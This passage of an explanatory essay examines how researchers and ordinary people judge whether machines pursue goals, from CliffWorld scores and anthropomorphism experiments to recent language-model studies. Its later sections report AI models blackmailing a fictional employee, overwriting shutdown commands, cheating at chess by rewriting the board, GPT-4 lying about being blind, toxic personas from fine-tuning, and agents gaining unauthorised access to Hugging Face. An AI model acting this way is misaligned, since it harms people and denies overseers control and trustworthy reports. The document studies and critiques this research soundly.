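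They tested the score in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid in which a player must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. They calculated the score for the best possible behaviour as they made the goal larger. The score was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, because more kinds of behaviour would get there anyway.

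They then had a program search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, instead of telling it the true one. The score with this searched-for goal stayed between about 32 and 35 throughout. The player always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did. In another experiment, they made the player act at random more often. The score, again with a searched-for goal, fell from 26.1 when 10% of the player's actions were random to 2.9 at 50% and less than 0.1 at 90%.

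CliffWorld is a small test, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems. The choice of goals is a deeper problem. If the test can treat a system's own actions as its goal, any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the highest possible score, because one can say it wanted to do what it did. A pocket calculator would get that score if the possible goals included showing particular digits after particular keys are pressed. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think there would be little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. The goal has to be an outcome beyond the system's own actions that it could fail to bring about. But if people don't think to include the goal a system actually has, its score will be misleadingly low.

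The score also applies only to the situations in which people measure it. The simple target-follower and the route-finder would score the same at the ten ordinary junctions because they make the same turns there. Likewise, the network's behaviour in the original CoinRun levels could not show whether it was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish a real goal from one that merely coincides with it. They also think that examining the inside of a network could eventually show which results it is aiming for, although they judged in 2024 that such methods were still at a very early stage.

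### Whether the answer depends on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with MEG. It argues that looking for goals inside a model also has problems, because it is unclear what should count as a goal. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes that researchers instead study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, especially ones with many interacting agents.

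The tests depend on their users' choices, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability their test produces is subjective. Some verdicts are still better supported than others. At the ten junctions, an observer has to choose an error rate for the goal-seeker. With a rate of 1% instead of 5%, the evidence against random turning is about 926 to 1, and with a rate of 20% it is still about 110 to 1, so the choice changes the strength of the evidence but not its direction. The verdict on the path where the triangle changed balloons is much less reliable, because it reversed when Orseau and colleagues changed one assumption. A sensible response is to try a range of reasonable assumptions and put more trust in verdicts that hold across them.

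The argument is also about measurement. Two doctors may need to agree on a definition before they can measure how severe an illness is, but this does not make the illness a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks that being an agent just means being easy to predict when treated as one will find the objection more serious than someone who takes successful prediction as evidence of agency.

### When nobody can explain the output

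The formal tests check whether a goal explains a system's behaviour, but some proposals look for behaviour that people cannot explain. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, argued that Turing's test encourages programmers to trick the judges. They named their proposed test after Lovelace because she thought that people should credit computers with minds only if computers originate things. A system passes if it produces an output and its designer cannot explain how.

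According to Vice, the test also requires that the output not be a hardware fluke and that the system be able to repeat the process that led to it. *The Lovelace Test Responds*, by tra38, quotes a passage in which a robot on a car assembly line mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a bumper. The designers like the result and see it as the start of a new type of car. According to the passage, the robot deserves no credit for inventing one, because the result came from a fault.

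These conditions make the test stricter than Turing's 1951 suggestion that a machine originates something when it does something interesting that nobody anticipated. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) also says that surprising results are not the same as creativity. The test does not count an observer's ignorance as evidence of origination, at least when the observer is an outsider. Turing used a secret program to challenge people to predict his computer's replies. That program would fail the test because Turing could explain every reply.

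Neural networks are a much harder case for this test. Lindsey and colleagues could explain how a language model added 36 and 59, but their method gave satisfying results for only a minority of the prompts they tried. If an output passed whenever researchers couldn't explain it, that sum would fail, while an equally ordinary output that their method couldn't explain might pass. Fewer of the model's outputs would pass as researchers improved their methods, even though the model itself hadn't changed. Someone could even train a small network only to add, and it would pass until somebody worked out how it did so.

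Defenders can reply that this sets the standard of explanation too high. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks agrees that programs often produce unexpected results, but his test is whether the programmer can explain them afterward. He holds that a program's answers always result from its programming. On this view, a language model's developers can explain its outputs well enough. They know how they trained it, what arithmetic it performs and that each output follows from that arithmetic, even if they have not traced every step.

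This reply stops opaque networks from passing too easily, but it would probably stop everything else too. Every output of a working computer follows from its program, its inputs and any random elements. If pointing this out counts as an explanation, no computer can pass, whether or not it pursues anything. tra38, who defends the test, accepts that it may be impossible to pass as originally designed. A test that no machine could pass assumes the wide conclusion, so it cannot be evidence for it. If the test demands a more detailed explanation, the result depends on how much the designers have found out, not on whether the system pursues anything.

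Bringsjord and colleagues were writing about minds and creativity, so their test is not necessarily at fault if it fails to detect agency. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, later proposed a version that doesn't depend on what designers can explain. As R&D World describes it, a human evaluator asks for a type of artefact that meets certain criteria, and a referee checks that the request is not impossible. The system passes if its product meets the criteria, which need not include beauty. This is closer to moving the target at each junction, because the evaluator can keep changing what counts as success.

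Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, reads one of Dennett's arguments about human freedom as implying that a machine becomes a candidate for agency only when its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanistically. Complexity does give people a practical reason to try explaining a system by its goals, as with AlphaGo's long list of numbers, but the attempt may fail. The randomly moving triangle was hard to predict as a device and slightly harder to predict as an agent. The weather is also too complex for anyone to follow in detail, and assuming that a storm has goals does not improve the forecast.

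Hooker rejects the requirement. He thinks an action is behaviour that can be explained both mechanically and by reasons the agent could give. A hiccup has only a mechanical explanation, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. He imagines owning a household robot whose programming he knows thoroughly. It leaves the dishes unwashed, and when he asks why, it says that its joints are starting to rust and its mechanic has advised it to avoid water until it has a protective coating. Hooker thinks he can reasonably regard the robot as an agent if he can routinely talk to it in this way, even though he could work out its behaviour from its program.

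On this view, being hard to understand counts against a machine's agency, because people can credit it with reasons only if they can discern them. But a machine's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The language model that added 36 and 59 described the schoolbook method when explaining its answer, although it had used another. Hooker's robot might also have learned to produce plausible excuses. Its owner could check by having the mechanic apply the coating and telling the robot. If it then washes the dishes, rust was probably one reason it refused.

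## Why people see agency in things that surprise them

Few people test a machine before they decide that it has a mind. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley says that drivers don't think about a car when it starts, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind" and get angry at it. Kasparov may have done something similar when he mistook a bug in Deep Blue for a plan.

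If surprise makes people see minds whether or not a mind is there, their impressions of surprising machines are poor evidence that the machines have minds. Psychologists have mostly studied this as part of anthropomorphism, crediting nonhuman things with humanlike traits. Their questionnaires often combine intentions with consciousness and emotions, so they measure something broader than agency.

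### Attribution without surprise

People can attribute minds to things without being surprised by them. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap like a door. When the students were asked to write down what happened, only one kept almost entirely to geometry. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people. The film didn't contradict any earlier experience of these shapes, because the students had none. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) quotes Heider's later remark that the film is a chaos of movements until viewers see motives in it, and then "a unified structure appears".

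ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, used keywords and rules to turn a typed sentence into a reply. In its best-known version, it imitated a psychotherapist. It often returned the user's own words with slight changes. When someone typed "my boyfriend made me come here", it replied "your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. Her request for privacy doesn't show that she believed the program understood her, but Weizenbaum was alarmed at how readily people confided in it.

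Surprise is therefore not necessary for people to see a mind in something. It may still make them more likely to do so.

### Unpredictable gadgets

*On seeing human* (2007) proposes that people anthropomorphize more when something readily brings human beings to mind, when they lack company, and when they want to understand something and deal with it effectively. Psychologists call this desire effectance motivation. People know a great deal about people, so they may use that knowledge to make sense of a thing they can't otherwise predict.

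Waytz and colleagues tested this idea in six studies, starting with a survey of students about their own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers had problems more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. The correlation was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Another 63 students were asked whether their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires, and the correlation was 0.34. A survey like this can't show that unpredictability caused these impressions, because computers that break down are also annoying and may be older.

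In the next four studies, the researchers changed how predictable a device seemed or how much people wanted to predict it. The last column of this table gives the difference between the average ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary, worked out from the figures they reported:

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Average rating of humanlike mind | Difference |
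|---|---|---|---|
| 32 people at a university | Whether descriptions made gadgets sound unpredictable | 2.02 against 1.69, out of 7 | 0.3 |
| 23 people in a brain scanner | The same | 2.73 against 1.58, out of 5 | 1.1 |
| 55 museum visitors | Whether a robot's answers were evenly mixed or mostly the same | 1.87 against 1.57 and 1.26, out of 5 | 0.7 |
| 63 people at a university | Whether people earned money for predicting a robot | 2.20 against 1.65, out of 7 | 0.5 |

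One of the gadgets was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no way to choose. Participants rated gadgets described the second way as more humanlike, but less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't just rating them higher on everything. Waytz and colleagues used a different calculation and reported larger effects for the first two experiments, 1.03 and 1.36. The average ratings were still low. Participants in the first experiment were told to take the questions literally, and an average of 2.02 on a scale that starts at 1 is close to "not at all".

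Waytz and colleagues used brain scans to test whether people who say that a gadget has a mind are only speaking figuratively. Thinking about the unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other people's minds. The researchers took this as a sign that the participants might not be speaking only in metaphor. But this region is also active in other tasks, such as processing rewards. The participants had also memorised which gadgets were unpredictable and passed a quiz on them before giving any ratings, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

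The museum visitors typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. A program answered at random, giving some visitors five of each answer and the rest eight of one and two of the other. For someone who knew these proportions, an answer would carry on average about 1 bit of surprisal in the even mixture and about 0.72 bits in the uneven ones. Visitors who got the even mixture saw more of a mind in Asimo than the mostly-yes and mostly-no groups taken together. But the difference between the even group and the mostly-yes group alone was small enough that it could easily have been chance.

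The experiment with money is especially useful because the robot did the same things for everyone, so nothing about the robot can explain why the two groups rated it differently. Participants watched six videos that stopped before the end. In one, a person hits the robot, which may then hit back or retract. Half of the participants had to predict what came next and earned a dollar for each correct answer. They rated the robot as having more of a mind than the other half did. But they also rated it slightly higher on qualities such as efficiency, so part of the difference may be because payment made people more generous with all their ratings.

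In the last study, 42 people described a dog, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers told them to treat two of the four as humanlike and to describe the other two objectively. Participants felt they understood and could predict the two they treated as humanlike slightly better, by 0.26 on a standardised scale. Waytz and colleagues did not check whether the predictions were any better. People may therefore find it satisfying to think of a machine as having a mind even when this does not help them predict what it will do.

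*The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes another way unpredictability could have this effect. An unpredictable thing may seem autonomous, and because people are autonomous too, it may seem more like a person in other ways. Waytz and colleagues had asked 39 people which sort of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. This suggests that the gadgets did not seem humanlike just because people think of humans as random.

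Later experiments with robots have given mixed results. Salem and colleagues (2013), in *To Err Is Human(-like)*, had a robot give people instructions with or without hand gestures. People found the robot more humanlike when it gestured, especially when some gestures didn't match its words, although the mismatches made people do worse at the task. Mirnig and colleagues (2017), in *To Err Is Robot*, programmed a robot to make mistakes. People liked the faulty robot better than the faultless one, but the researchers found no significant difference in how humanlike the two seemed. With only 45 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that every unexpected action makes a machine seem to have a mind.

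### A robot that cheats

In the best-known experiment on a surprising robot, the robot cheated at a game. In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and two colleagues at Yale had people play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot. According to Hart, in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, there were 20 rounds and three conditions. Nico played fairly in the first condition, announced the wrong result on three of the rounds in the second, and changed its hand after seeing the other player's in the third.

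*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in both cheating conditions rated the game as less fair and honest. The results also suggested that people attributed more mental states to the robot when it cheated.

Cheating is unexpected in a robot, but it also helps the robot and harms the other player. Litoiu and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, separated the effect of surprise from the effect of who benefits. In their version, with 83 participants, the robot always changed its hand, but the change could turn a loss into a win, a win into a loss, or either into a tie. People were much more likely to protest when it turned a loss into a win, and also more likely to report having seen the change at all. A robot that turns its own win into a loss is behaving at least as strangely, so strangeness alone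 can't explain the reaction. People seem to have responded to the robot's gain or to their own loss.

Ullman and colleagues compared a cheating robot with a cheating human being. They showed people videos of the game Battleship, in which a player called Kevin either played honestly or moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. For some viewers Kevin was a man, and for others he was a small humanoid robot. After exclusions there were 179 participants, who rated Kevin from 1 to 7:

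| Rating | Man, honest | Man, cheating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |

Cheating raised the intentionality ratings of both the robot and the man. The effect was moderate, explaining about 12% of the variation in the ratings after accounting for other factors. The rise was about half as large for the robot as for the man, but this difference could be due to chance. Cheating also made the robot seem more intelligent and the man less so. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers found cheating novel and surprising in a robot and counted it as a sign of intelligence.

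They connect the rise in intentionality with the philosopher Joshua Knobe's earlier finding that people are readier to call a side effect intentional when it is bad. In the studies of unpredictable devices, too, some of the apparent effect of surprise may come from being thwarted. A computer crash surprises the owner and also does some harm, and Waytz and colleagues cite experiments in which people more often blamed an intentional agent for events that were either unexpected or bad.

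### What infants expect

Experiments on infants show that people respond to the pattern of goal-directed behaviour from a very early age. Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró (1995), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, relied on the fact that infants look longer at things they don't expect. The experiment went like this:

1. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle that approached a large one, jumping over a barrier in between. They saw it again and again until they lost interest.
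2. The researchers removed the barrier.
3. In one test, the small circle made the same jump as before, over nothing. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, which the infants had never seen it do.

The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new, straight path, so novelty alone didn't explain their attention. Another group, who had first seen the same jumps with the barrier standing where it blocked nothing, showed no such preference, so the jump itself wasn't the cause. The infants who looked longer had apparently expected the circle to take the most direct route available to its goal.

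In the studies of gadgets and robots, people saw a mind after they were surprised, whereas the infants in this study first saw the circle as having a goal and were surprised when it moved in a way that the goal didn't explain. The infants may not have thought that the circle wanted anything. Gergely and Csibra later argued that infants can connect an action, a goal and an obstacle without attributing mental states.

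The moving thing does not have to look alive, either. Ullman and colleagues cite a study in which infants attributed goals to the motion of a humanoid robot. Csibra (2008), in *Goal Attribution to Inanimate Agents by 6.5-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants attributed goals even to a box, provided that it varied its route to the same place. This is close to the test of moving a target to see whether a robot follows it, so people's early sense of agency responds to some of the right evidence. That sense can still be fooled by an animated circle, which has no goals because an animator drew every movement.

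### What makes a language model seem to have a mind

Language models give people many more cues than a circle does. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reports that people anthropomorphise robots more when the robots look human, speak, gesture or seem to belong to the same group as the people themselves. A chatbot usually has no body, but it writes fluently and calls itself "I".

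Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 people in the United States for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*. Two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more often gave higher ratings. Regular users should be less easily surprised by what it writes, so one would not expect this pattern if surprise were the main reason people see a mind in it. But the survey can't show that use raised the ratings, because people who already saw a mind in ChatGPT may have chosen to use it more.

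In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to judge how conscious Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, seemed in 99 passages from its conversations. They compared eight features of the text, including how unexpected it was. They singled out the model's reflection on its own thinking and expression of its own emotions as making it seem more conscious. Passages that mainly displayed knowledge made it seem less conscious. People often write about their own thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on human writing could learn to imitate this.

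*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) found that the models it tested often expressed empathy, approved of what users told them and wrote in the first person. Most of the humanlike behaviours first appeared after several exchanges. A study with 1,101 people confirmed that such behaviour predicted how humanlike users found a model.

Unpredictability may also put people off a technology. Syed and Mistareehi (2026), in *Attributes conducive to anthropomorphism in artificial intelligence*, list it among the perceptions that hinder public acceptance of AI, along with mistrust and fears that the media amplify. The participants who attributed more of a mind to unpredictable gadgets also found them less attractive. However, these surveys of chatbot users are mostly about consciousness or human likeness. Someone could believe that a language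 model pursues goals without believing that it feels anything, so researchers would need to ask about goals separately to find out what leads people to the first belief.

### Two opposite errors

People can see an agent where there is none. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie suggested that this tendency is useful because a hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear risks much less than one who makes the opposite mistake. If he is right, people should see agents too often. The experiments fit this prediction, but they don't show how the tendency arose.

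A person's strong feeling that a chatbot has intentions is weak evidence if the chatbot's style would produce the same feeling whether or not it had them. This doesn't show that the chatbot lacks intentions, because explaining why someone has a feeling doesn't settle whether it is correct. The experiments on gadgets show that unpredictability can make people see a mind in an alarm clock, but they are about the observers and leave open what any particular machine is doing.

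The opposite mistake is to dismiss goal-directed behaviour because a machine shows it. People make similar mistakes about living things. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to see humanlike traits in other animals, and Waytz and colleagues point out that people sometimes treat other human beings as animals or objects. Viewers of the Battleship videos may have discounted the robot's cheating in this way, since cheating raised the robot's intentionality rating by less than it raised the man's. But they may have had good reason, because a robot in a video is probably following a script.

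The claim that a machine has no goal can turn out to be wrong. If a robot keeps finding new routes to a lamp when an experimenter tries to stop it, calling it "only a machine" doesn't explain its success. Anyone who denies that the robot is seeking the lamp needs another explanation that predicts those routes at least as well. Anyone who sees a mind in the alarm clock Clocky likewise needs more evidence than their inability to predict which way it will run.

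## What surprising behaviour in recent AI systems shows

In 2025 and 2026, language models surprised people who study them for a living, not just people who know little about how they work, as with a runaway alarm clock. Some results were alarming, and researchers disagreed about whether to call them accidents of training or the pursuit of goals. For each case, it helps to ask who was surprised, what the developers had specified, and whether the system kept reaching the same result when its circumstances changed.

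### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes these examples as 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" is the field's word for behaviour that conflicts with what people want from a system.

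*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was discovered by accident. Experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a downloadable model, and that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational did not produce it either. Because that code was still insecure, the flaws alone cannot have caused the change.

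Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, and its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not have this effect. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. A reward contains far less information than a complete answer to imitate, so they suggested that training was drawing on something already in the model.

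To find it, they broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and picked out the ten that most strongly controlled the harmful answers. They named the most powerful one "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns how villains talk from ordinary text, and the fine-tuning makes it talk that way more often.

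Li and colleagues think the idea of an evil persona explains too little. They took 822 test prompts and measured how close each one was to the fine-tuning examples, using the model's internal values from before the fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it comes from whichever layer of each network gave the best prediction, though many other layers showed the same pattern. When they simply instructed four models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

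They also found an internal direction associated with harmful answers in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, and removed that direction from a version of the same model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. If both versions had acquired the same persona, this should have reduced the share of misaligned answers. Instead the share rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical version's own direction cut it to 1.3%. The two accounts may still be compatible, since they rest partly on different models, and a persona could be active mainly for prompts that resemble the training examples.

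It is hard to say how common the effect is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. But Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers in several reasonable ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Some of the reported effect may therefore come from fine-tuning on anything unusual. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to the length of the answers in the two datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave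 in markedly different ways.

Nobody had specified that the model should suggest robbing banks, and the advice surprised experts, but it is still weak evidence of agency. These tests mostly ask a model a question and score its answer, so they don't show whether the model would keep pursuing a result. A model that aimed to harm people could give the same list of ways to make money as one that had only learned to talk like a villain. To tell them apart, researchers would have to set tasks in which doing harm takes several steps, block some of the steps, and see whether the model found others.

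*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), like the work of Li and colleagues, predicted a model's later scores from its internal state before fine-tuning. Someone who had measured that state would have found the harmful answers less surprising.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests that come closer to showing agency, because the models could act. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the first test, in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 oversaw the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. In the best-known scenario, a model pursuing a goal learns from the emails that an employee who may block that goal is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies and found blackmail rates as high as 96%.

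Anthropic described the behaviour in strongly mental terms, saying in a passage reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) that it came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". In qualifications that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that the models generally preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals and turned to harmful ones when the researchers had closed those off. It also said that it knew of no such case outside a test at the time. Fortune (2025) also reported Anthropic's warning that it had set up the tests to force the models' behaviour.

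Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, replied to this and similar studies by comparing them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Stories like this persuaded many people that apes could make sentences, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and began "Give orange me give eat orange".

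Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want. They list four:

- Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In a famous story, GPT-4 got past a test meant to keep out bots by hiring a worker online and claiming to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.
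- Many studies lack a control condition. In one well-known paper, models that researchers had instructed to underperform did so, which may show only that models follow instructions.
- Few studies say in advance what would count as scheming.
- Researchers use words such as "pretend" and "willing" that their results do not justify.

One of their examples repeats Kasparov's mistake almost exactly. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included moves that were merely unexpected, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though such moves may just be bad ones.

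They object to the blackmail scenario because it ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. They also suggest retelling such stories with nothing frightening in them. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better. A model that wavers between finishing its work and letting itself be shut down may be doing the same thing, but only the second case sounds like a threat to humanity. They compare a language model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

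### What the ape comparison leaves standing

Summerfield and colleagues consider several objections to their criticism. One is that a single example justifies alarm if the worst case is bad enough. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of calls will show which. Another objection is that AI systems improve quickly while chimpanzees do not. They concede that the comparison breaks down here, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish before they have run every control. A third is that scheming can be part of following instructions. They answer that the behaviour would then be much less worrying and would not warrant the word "scheming".

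Their case against strong claims about scheming is good. But scheming requires secrecy and a goal that conflicts with people's wishes, and agency requires neither. Their alternative explanations often still involve a goal. Terrace suggested that chimpanzees signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. That is a reason to deny that Nim was using grammar, but he certainly wanted the orange. Similarly, a model that blackmails someone because people instructed it to achieve a goal at all costs may be pursuing that goal, even though people gave it the goal.

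In similar tests, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and then told them to shut down, and some models overwrote the shutdown command. According to Gupta and colleagues, a later investigation found that much of this behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Even if its goal isn't survival, a system that removes an obstacle so that it can finish its maths problems is behaving in a goal-directed way.

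The comparison with actors is harder to answer, because a model continuing a melodrama might write a blackmail message because one seems to fit the story. Anthropic's finding that models turned to harm when other routes were closed is some evidence of a goal, since the models changed their methods to pursue the same end. But the researchers also made the affair easy to find, so a model following the cues of the story would have done much the same. Researchers could separate the two explanations by leaving the affair in the emails but removing the employee's power to interfere. Blackmail would then be useless to a model pursuing its goal, but the most dramatic part of the story would still be there.

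### Measuring how hard a model tries

Researchers can also avoid melodrama and study goal-directed behaviour in dull tasks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They defined its goal-directedness on a task as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

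Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm if it used its abilities fully, and it reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it uses the abilities it has fully.

Everitt and colleagues simulated tasks in which the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high and a model could measure them as often as it liked. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, or 1 cm for a 10 cm block, but averaging 25 measurements reduces that to 0.2 cm. The researchers first tested how well each model could estimate a single block's height, then used the results to simulate how well it should do when it had to measure several blocks and then build. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the simulation replaced one action in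 five with a random one and interrupted the model with irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, generated a comment that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower from the figures it had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, scoring very high even with the random interference. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each of them.

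A pocket calculator would score a perfect 1 on this measure, because it does each addition in a long column of figures exactly as well as it would do that addition alone. The formula assumes that the system has been given a goal and measures how fully it uses its abilities. It does not test whether the system can pursue goals at all. A low score doesn't prove that a system can't pursue goals, either. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goals in their prompts, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may not be fully using its abilities, or it may be pursuing brevity as well as height.

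These models are now old. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought before answering, because they often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

### A maze and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, under systematically varied conditions. The model saw a maze as a grid of text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids.

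They then reflected or rotated the mazes, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did, so it passed the moving-target test from the ten junctions. A system that had merely learned to favour moving up or right would have done worse when the goal was down and to the left.

It did less well when they put a key in the maze:

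| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door on the only route | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The key was useless because there was no door to open, but the model still sometimes went to get it. In that maze, 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys in games with progress.

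The researchers also trained a small network to read the maze's layout from the model's internal values, which recovered about 70% of the squares correctly. The decoded maps showed roughly where the model and its goal were, but showed the walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to head for the goal. But the researchers could change the model's moves only by altering its values at every layer at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

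The maze experiment is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than any of the blackmail scenarios, although it is not frightening or even very surprising. The researchers told the model its goal, and when they changed the maze, it reached the same place by different moves. But this is evidence only about small mazes and one fairly small model.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. One of the three later wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* for Planned Obsolescence, which calls the incident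 "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. She investigates AI risks professionally, so unfamiliarity with what such systems do can't explain her surprise.

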